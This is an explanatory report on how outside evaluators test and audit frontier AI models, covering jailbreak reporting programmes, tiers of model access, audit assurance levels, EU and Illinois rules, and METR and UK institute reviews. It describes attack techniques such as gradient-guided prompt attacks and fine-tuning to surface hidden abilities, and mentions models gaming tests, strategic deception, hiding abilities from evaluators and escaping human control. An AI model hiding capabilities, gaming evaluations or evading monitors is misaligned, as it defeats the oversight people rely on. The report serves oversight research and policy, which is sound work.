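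Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks is more open than the weapons programme. It started after the US government reportedly suspended access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model, days after launch, over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think its openness is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk.

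In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, announced an industry-wide legal safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if others sue them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Adoption is voluntary, and a promise not to sue does not prevent a company from closing a researcher's account.

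### Coordinated flaw reporting

Even a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may have no effective way to report it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Earlier that year, Longpre and 33 co-authors had proposed a shared reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard form describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would offer a safe harbour and pay "flaw bounties". A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected and, after a delay, to the public.

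The proposal is modeled on the software bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find security holes. Longpre points out in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that software companies were once unwilling to listen to such reports too. But AI flaws differ from software bugs in ways that the proposal tries to address. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer only once in fifty attempts, so people reporting a flaw are asked how often it occurs. The flaw may be bad medical advice or racial bias, which a security bounty would not cover. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and telling one developer doesn't protect the others' customers. For software, the CERT Coordination Center has passed reports to affected companies since 1988.

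In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 ways of reporting AI flaws and found that they were hard to find, collected inconsistent information and rarely shared reports. The team built a free online tool that turns one submission into a standard report for many recipients. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all. When it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Researchers could download the report and send it to other organisations themselves.

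Developers may be slow to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some would rather not acknowledge a report, because it could later help someone suing them prove negligence. A public record of reported flaws would make it harder to conceal such warnings, but it would not list the tests that found nothing. Readers could learn that a model had ten known jailbreaks without knowing how many people had looked for them.

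## Proposals and rules for giving evaluators deeper access

People who test a chatbot through an ordinary account have few ways to look for flaws that its answers don't reveal. Since 2022, researchers have proposed ways for developers to give evaluators deeper access without handing over the system. In July 2026, the European Commission and the state of Illinois adopted rules that can require developers to provide some of this access.

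### From structured access to a research interface

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle course between publishing an AI system and keeping it private. The developer lets people use the system without giving them a copy, limits what they can do with it, and prevents them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around those limits. The main aim was to let people use safe capabilities while keeping dangerous ones from spreading. Shevlane also discussed letting outsiders study a model's internals in this way, and having governments require a minimum level of access. One objection is that structured access centralises control, because whoever holds the only copy of a model decides who may study it.

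In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access outside researchers needed. Charnock and colleagues cite their work in support of a special interface that would give evaluators some grey-box and white-box tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each already offered part of this by letting users choose among some sampling algorithms, the rules for picking a model's next word.

### The argument against black-box audits

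Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box testers cannot separate a model from its filters, and their results depend heavily on which questions they think to ask. A hiring system might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer that knows the test questions can make this worse by correcting the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

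Rare failures show how much a tester gains from a little more access. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a black-box tester must send the prompt about 30,000 times. A tester who can read the next-word probabilities can take one particular dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model is to give it:

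P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability of the next word, given the prompt and the words before it. The calculation takes a single pass through the model. It covers only the wording the tester has in mind, so the result is a minimum for the rate of dangerous answers.

Casper and colleagues list the tests that each kind of access allows:

| Access | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
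| Queries only | Standard test questions, handmade jailbreaks, jailbreaks developed on other models, automated trial and error |
| Next-word probabilities | Automated attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| Gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output | Attacks that calculate which changes to a prompt will help most |
| Weights and activations | Attacks on the model's internal state, and interpretability research into how it reaches an answer |
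| Fine-tuning | Searches for harmful abilities that the model does not normally show |
| Documents, training data and source code | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model, and better-aimed tests of other kinds |

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which evaluators can run any process on a model but cannot copy it. This arrangement allows every test of the model in the table, so a developer can keep the weights and still permit the tests that depend on them.

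*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper, puts more value on simple queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces evidence about how the system behaves. That last advantage depends on testing the version that customers use, with the same filters and instructions.

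The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since both accept a role for queries and for deeper access. The difference has mattered more in politics. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied over the EU's AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. That argument is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about what a language model learned in training, but it is much weaker against access to the weights.

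It is harder to say how much tests of the leading commercial models would improve with deeper access. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in models whose weights anyone can download, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried such methods on a closed model.

### Three Access Levels for testing a model

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues proposed defining it through three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3). Each level specifies what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have.

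AL1 gives evaluators black-box access, but with fewer restrictions and more information than an ordinary customer gets. They can query a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, switch off the filters and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They also receive the system prompt, a description of the safeguards and what the company says about its own test results. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

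At AL2, evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, read next-word probabilities, control how the model samples its words and see how the filters respond. The developer explains in detail how it ran its own tests. This level might suit a model much more capable than the last one.

AL3 adds full access to the activations, gradients and filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for the largest jumps in capability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the outside evaluation.

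They match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, and they accept that others may read the code differently. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, since companies have already offered many of its elements to evaluators or customers.

The scheme is less clear about time. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 evaluators have too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones. But AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days, which the researchers say elsewhere is enough for such work. The one-week evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not have met even the lowest level.

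The labels also vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. An evaluation report is therefore easier to interpret if it lists what the evaluators could do instead of just calling their access "grey-box".

### Four AI Assurance Levels for auditing a company

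Even a perfect test of one model can give a false picture of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company might sell a well-controlled chatbot while its staff use a more dangerous model internally. It might give the chatbot a new tool the week after the test, or secure its public website but leave its model weights poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far an audit has ruled out such errors.

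An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and examines one system. The auditors can query several versions of it, switch off filters and see some internal documents, but they largely take the company's word for how it works. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors get grey-box access, internal records and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can reveal carelessness or cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

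At AAL-3, auditors work with the company for years, with white-box access to all its models and authority to examine any process. They also track its use of computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. The audited company may no longer be the one paying them.

AAL-4 is for cases where the company might go to great lengths to cheat. Several teams would carry out unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident records and take some chips apart to look for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty and suggest it might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year.

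In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It suggested that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the two higher levels possibly in 2027 if investment began soon. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI models, so they might gain work from the recommendations. However, the paper describes the limits of each level in unusual detail.

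### One safety claim at each level

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a safety claim. The table shows what an evaluator might say about this claim after a reassuring result. The wording is illustrative and is based on the access and limits described in the two schemes.

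| Level | Possible conclusion | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | With refusals and filters removed, our prompts produced no meaningful help | Better prompts might have worked |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning the model on relevant data did not bring out the ability either | The model may have hidden the ability in a way that fine-tuning did not undo |
| AL3 | We found no sign of the ability in its internals or training data | Tools for reading a model's internals may have missed it |
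| AAL-1 | In a few weeks of testing, we found no evidence against the claim | The company's account of the model may be wrong |
| AAL-2 | We reproduced the company's tests, on the same model that customers use | The company may have problems in areas we did not sample |
| AAL-3 | We can see all major training runs and found no undisclosed model with the ability | The company may have compromised our monitoring |
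| AAL-4 | The evidence holds up even if the company tried to deceive us | The company may have used a method of cheating that nobody knows about |

The Access Levels show how thoroughly evaluators could search one model, while the higher Assurance Levels show how far evaluators can trust what the company told them. A team with AL3 access to one model could still know nothing about a more dangerous model at the same company.

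Neither scheme includes an estimate of the share of real flaws evaluators would catch at each level. In the worked example from the first section, doubling that share cut the chance of a flaw after a clean report by more than half. Nobody knows whether moving from AL1 to AL2 would help that much or hardly at all. Researchers could find out by planting known flaws in test models and counting how many of those flaws different teams find with each kind of access.

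### The case for restricting access

Developers most fear the theft of a model's weights, because a thief could run the model without filters or monitoring and the developer could never take it back. The information that makes an evaluator's tests more powerful can also make the weights easier to steal, even if the evaluator has no copy of them. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients might help an attacker reconstruct some of its weights.

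A dishonest evaluator could misuse a model without stealing anything, for example by asking one that lacks refusal training for help with a cyberattack. Honest evaluators also produce dangerous material that someone could steal, such as a list of prompts that defeat a filter or a transcript about a particular pathogen.

Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, including how they choose and clean their training data. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass useful knowledge from one to another. Developers cannot lift every restriction, because privacy law limits who may see certain data and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing some technical information.

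Auditors could use records of real use to check whether the safeguards work for actual customers. But sharing these records raises a privacy problem that access to a model does not, because the customers never agreed to let an auditor read them.

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. When they send the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. If it later trains a model on those questions, the model may pass the test without becoming safer. The evaluator then needs to write a new test, but may not realise that the old one is no longer reliable.

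Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think existing safeguards can probably manage the risk, but give no figures on how often leaks have happened. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, though they don't blame evaluators. Given how much harm a stolen model could do, a developer has good reason to keep its weights on its own machines and to limit access to customers' conversations. Security is a much weaker reason to give evaluators only one week, or to stop them from switching off the filters under supervision. Deeper access also takes staff time, particularly at a company that has never arranged it before.

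### Secure rooms, staged access and enclaves

Companies in other industries already let outsiders examine valuable secrets. During a merger, a company may place documents in a "clean room", a separate physical or digital space, where a "clean team" with no role in competitive decisions can read them. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors, who might work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices. These arrangements protect the developer well but do less for the evaluator, because a developer that monitors the devices may also be able to see the tests.

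Staged access limits the number of people who see the most sensitive material. Evaluators begin with temporary accounts and only the information they need, and get more when there is a reason. If developers grant deeper access only after a shallow test finds a problem, evaluators will never look more closely at systems whose flaws the shallow test missed. In the worked example, restricted tests missed 360 of the 600 flawed systems, and none of those would reach the second stage. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the level of access on how capable or risky the model appears to be, though somebody still has to judge that before the evaluation.

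Secure enclaves could keep the evaluator's questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and both agree on which program will run and what results it will output. OpenMined, a privacy technology group, tried this on Nvidia's H100 chips with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials have so far covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

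Enclaves probably suit a fixed set of questions better than exploratory work, in which each question depends on the last answer. Both sides also have to be online at the same time. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data involved. A developer might be able to use one to prove a model's test score without showing anyone the model. Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

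Neither method shows by itself that the tested model is the one being sold. To check this, Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical "signatures" from a model's outputs, which auditors could compare with those of the public product. As of January 2026, developers could protect themselves with methods that other industries had used for years, but the tools for protecting evaluators' tests were still experimental.

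### Voluntary assessment and compulsory access

The rules differ mainly in who decides how much an evaluator can see:

| Arrangement | Who sets the access | Depth | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum approach | The developer | The "minimum information necessary" | Voluntary industry practice |
| EU code of practice | The developer, within its commitments under the code | "Appropriate" access, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations | Published in 2025; commits companies that sign |
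| Commission evaluations under the AI Act | The European Commission | Up to weights, source code and everything employees can use | Detailed rules in force since 10 August 2026 |
| Illinois audits | State law, with security conditions set by the developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Signed into law in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |

The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessors: checking the developer's own work, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on factors such as the model's risk and the assessors' qualifications.

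This has practical advantages. A developer knows which of its models are approaching a dangerous level of capability, and it can assign biologists to the tests where they would be most useful. The Forum also recommends repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a safety threshold, and warns against treating an absence of evidence as evidence of safety.

But the developer has to judge whether its own work needs checking. If it wrongly believes a model is far from dangerous, it may not invite the people who could correct it. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the "minimum information necessary" is, because that depends on what the developer has left out. The Forum says that ways of sharing assessors' findings still need work.

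Companies that sign the EU code must do more. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring developers to give outsiders who monitor a released model access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to its chains of thought. They infer that evaluators should have the same access before release. Depending on the risk and the type of test, developers must also share system prompts, training data and earlier test results. A reluctant company could still argue for a narrow reading of the code's term "appropriate".

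### The European Commission's power to inspect models

The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page on that part of the AI Act, states that the EU's AI Office may itself evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying when the information it has gathered is not enough. Developers that refuse access face fines. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

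The Act mentions only access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft regulation specified that these could include the weights and the computers that run the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, supported this in April. According to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission adopted the final version on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August.

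The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), keeps both. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change a model's state while using it, and for every kind of access the developer gives its own employees. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, so a low cap on queries could break the rules. The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

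The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Enclaves try to solve the same problem with hardware. A legal order is simpler, but the Commission would need a way to check that the developer had complied.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the most experienced people, since developers have been the main source of access to unreleased models. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but it cannot choose a replacement.

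On paper, these powers go well beyond what any developer is known to have given outside evaluators by January 2026. But they are for investigations, and the regulation does not make evaluation a routine step before release. Academics cannot use them to demand access for their own research. The experts must protect business secrets, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish their findings. The Commission could therefore learn that a model was dangerous and act on it while hospitals or schools using the model saw little of the evidence.

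### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois's law will require publication but guarantee less access to the model. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits starting a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

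The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor each year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A very capable model trained with fewer calculations would not meet the computing threshold. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety rules, which require it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and avoid false or misleading statements about those risks.

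The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The Act does not explicitly give the auditor a right to query the model, fine-tune it or inspect its weights. An auditor could argue that checking a safety statement requires some of this access, but a developer could reply that the audit concerns compliance and that documents are enough. If the developer's view prevails, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran its biological weapons test as promised without finding out whether the test was sound.

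The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable precautions for material that could help a thief, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to document a complicated problem. The Act does not require the developer to use the least restrictive precaution that would work.

The rules on payment are stricter than the definition of independence in the first section. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions do not stop it from switching to a more sympathetic one the following year. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, since at Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest company covered about 0.2% of its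 annual revenue.

The Act does most to limit selective disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must list the people involved, their methods and the information they reviewed. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers will know an audit was due and can draw their own conclusions if no report appears, whereas buyers had no such warning about the missing antidepressant trials.

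Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with billions in revenue may care more about the embarrassment of a critical report than about the fine.

Federal law could change the Illinois audits before they begin. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes Illinois and other states pressing ahead about six months after President Donald Trump warned states against regulating AI. The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal law instead if the state's emergency management agency designates it as a substitute, but that law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override the Illinois law without requiring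 any audits in its place.

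## Testing new AI models by agreement with the developer

In late 2026, an outsider who wants to test a leading commercial model before release usually needs the developer's consent. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, and the European Commission can inspect a model only as part of an investigation. A developer that consents offers the evaluator deeper access than a customer gets, and in return it normally gains some control over what the evaluator may publish.

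*Under the radar?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, already described evaluations as voluntary and left to the company's discretion. Evaluators without existing ties to a developer had limited access.

### The terms OpenAI offers testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms as they stood a year before its November 2026 pilots with evaluators inside the company. It describes three kinds of work. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model and reaches its own conclusion. In a methodology review, outsiders comment on tests that OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI also asks specialists, such as biologists, to try the model on tasks from their field and report in a survey how much it helped.

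OpenAI chooses who tests its models. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, it named the groups that had tested its o3 model before release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measured how well o3 could work on its own and whether it gamed its tests. Apollo Research looked for strategic deception, and Pattern Labs tested the model's hacking skills. The US and UK government institutes also took part. xAI and Zhipu answered the question too. One had commissioned no outside tests before release, and the other would not name its testers.

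The longest continuous access that any o3 tester had was between two and three weeks. That is at most 15 business days, fewer than the 20 in the EU's code of practice. Testers worked on early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and on the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. Some could query a model without safety training or filters. That level of access is close to the lowest of the three Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. By default, OpenAI provides only models that are ready for the public, and it decides when a safety question justifies more access.

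OpenAI offers to pay every tester, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

Testers also sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts, which let testers use their work in research papers if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not limit it to those grounds. Other clauses might, but outsiders cannot easily find out because the contract's terms are confidential.

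Once a model is on sale, testers may study the public version and publish without approval. But the contract treats any version or snapshot OpenAI has not released as non-public, so findings about an early checkpoint can stay confidential even while customers are using the finished model. Under one extract from the contract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but OpenAI will probably have replaced the model by then. OpenAI also makes the final decision on how its system cards describe outsiders' findings, though it shows the testers its summaries first.

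As written, these terms are stricter than the ones Perelman rejected, since ETS would have let him publish as long as he did not name its product. OpenAI has a better reason for its terms than ETS had, because its testers see products that competitors have not seen.

Evaluators also take precautions. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers working on them, who use code names and do not tell colleagues which developer is involved. This reassures developers, but it also prevents outsiders from listing the tests in progress, which they would need to do to detect selective disclosure.

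### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

In 2025 OpenAI planned to release the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone download the model and fine-tune it for harmful purposes. OpenAI first did this kind of fine-tuning itself to test whether the model could reach "High" capability, a danger level in its safety policy, in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry. It invited METR and others to review the method rather than repeat the experiments, arguing that few outsiders had the necessary infrastructure.

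For its review, published in October 2025, METR read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on a model other than gpt-oss. It also met the researchers, but it did not run its own tests of gpt-oss. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider what a better-funded attacker could do.

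METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so whether OpenAI called a model High might depend on its ProtocolQA score. OpenAI switched to a corrected version of the test, because the old one had overestimated performance, and added similar material to the fine-tuning data.

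OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, probably because METR regarded one as only partly addressed. That recommendation, one of the six urgent ones, asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first described its decision as a holistic process. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers who saw gpt-oss's scores therefore could not tell what score OpenAI would have considered dangerous.

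OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. The reference had been part of METR's discussion of the missing criteria. OpenAI asked for the removal because it considers the content of drafts confidential.

OpenAI therefore used its right of approval to remove a relevant detail from a critical passage, but the criticism stayed in and METR could tell readers about the deletion. The deletion does not prove that OpenAI was hiding something damaging. Authors change drafts for many mundane reasons, and a company might stop showing reviewers its drafts if it expected them to publish every change. But readers cannot judge how much the detail mattered, and METR's assurance that the deletion did not affect its conclusions comes from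 a text that OpenAI approved.

METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. Replying to a question online, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato also said that the conclusions had not changed. A list like this reveals very little of the removed material, but it lets readers see what kind of evidence is missing.

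### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They did about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

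METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

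Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

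Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company had doubled its rate of progress, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down has reason to be wary of spreading that knowledge. But the same information is worth money to Anthropic, and readers cannot tell which redactions were for safety and which were for business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both motives for withholding information, since some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

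The redactions are a particular problem because METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to relying on evaluators' opaque judgement. There are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator cannot simply certify that a company passed a standard test.

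The same project led METR to criticise Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

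METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how the model was used.

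These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator with the developer's permission can publish unwelcome findings. The access also made the August criticism possible, since a reader of the public report could not have compared it with the private one. However, METR may be unusually free to criticise because it depends on donations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Readers also cannot know which criticisms evaluators have softened or dropped.

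METR's access and terms have varied from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether.

| Review | What METR could examine | Developer's power over the text | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss method, October 2025 | Draft paper, data description, transcripts, a meeting | Approval before publication | One reference removed |
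| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Minor edits, no redactions |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

Although Anthropic had the most power over the October report, it redacted nothing from it. It redacted a great deal from the November report, presumably because METR had seen far more that Anthropic had reason to withhold. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness, since a report with none may come from evaluators who saw very little.

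### The UK institute and GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, but it has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models since it was set up in 2023. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 show how this arrangement can go wrong even when the developer cooperates. The institute found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual cyberattack tasks. OpenAI nevertheless planned to offer a version to the public, with safeguards that would block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

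Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked.

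The institute's finding probably made the product safer, since it gave OpenAI a specific flaw to fix before launch. But the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix was good enough, and blocking every jailbreak that testers have verified is easier than blocking new ones. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may have been robust, and that OpenAI could also monitor users and ban accounts. A repeat test on the launch version could have settled whether the fix was good enough, but OpenAI had no duty to wait for one.

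### Models withheld from the UK in September 2026

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said that only some US organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad.

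Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

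A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim is reasonable if a model can find weaknesses in government computers, but it does not explain why a close ally could not run its tests at the same time. The official also said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in the spring, when the institute tested GPT-5.5 before launch and had access to an earlier Mythos model. If US agencies had tested those models first, the policy may already have existed, but it did not prevent the institute from getting access.

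It is also not certain that the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Anthropic's announcement is consistent with that. The early headlines presented the omission as Anthropic's choice, which may have put too much of the blame on the company.

US policy on access had already tightened over the summer. In June, President Trump created a voluntary 30-day window in which developers could let security agencies review their most cyber-capable models, but the government could not use it to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign tester now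 needed approval from both the developer and the administration.

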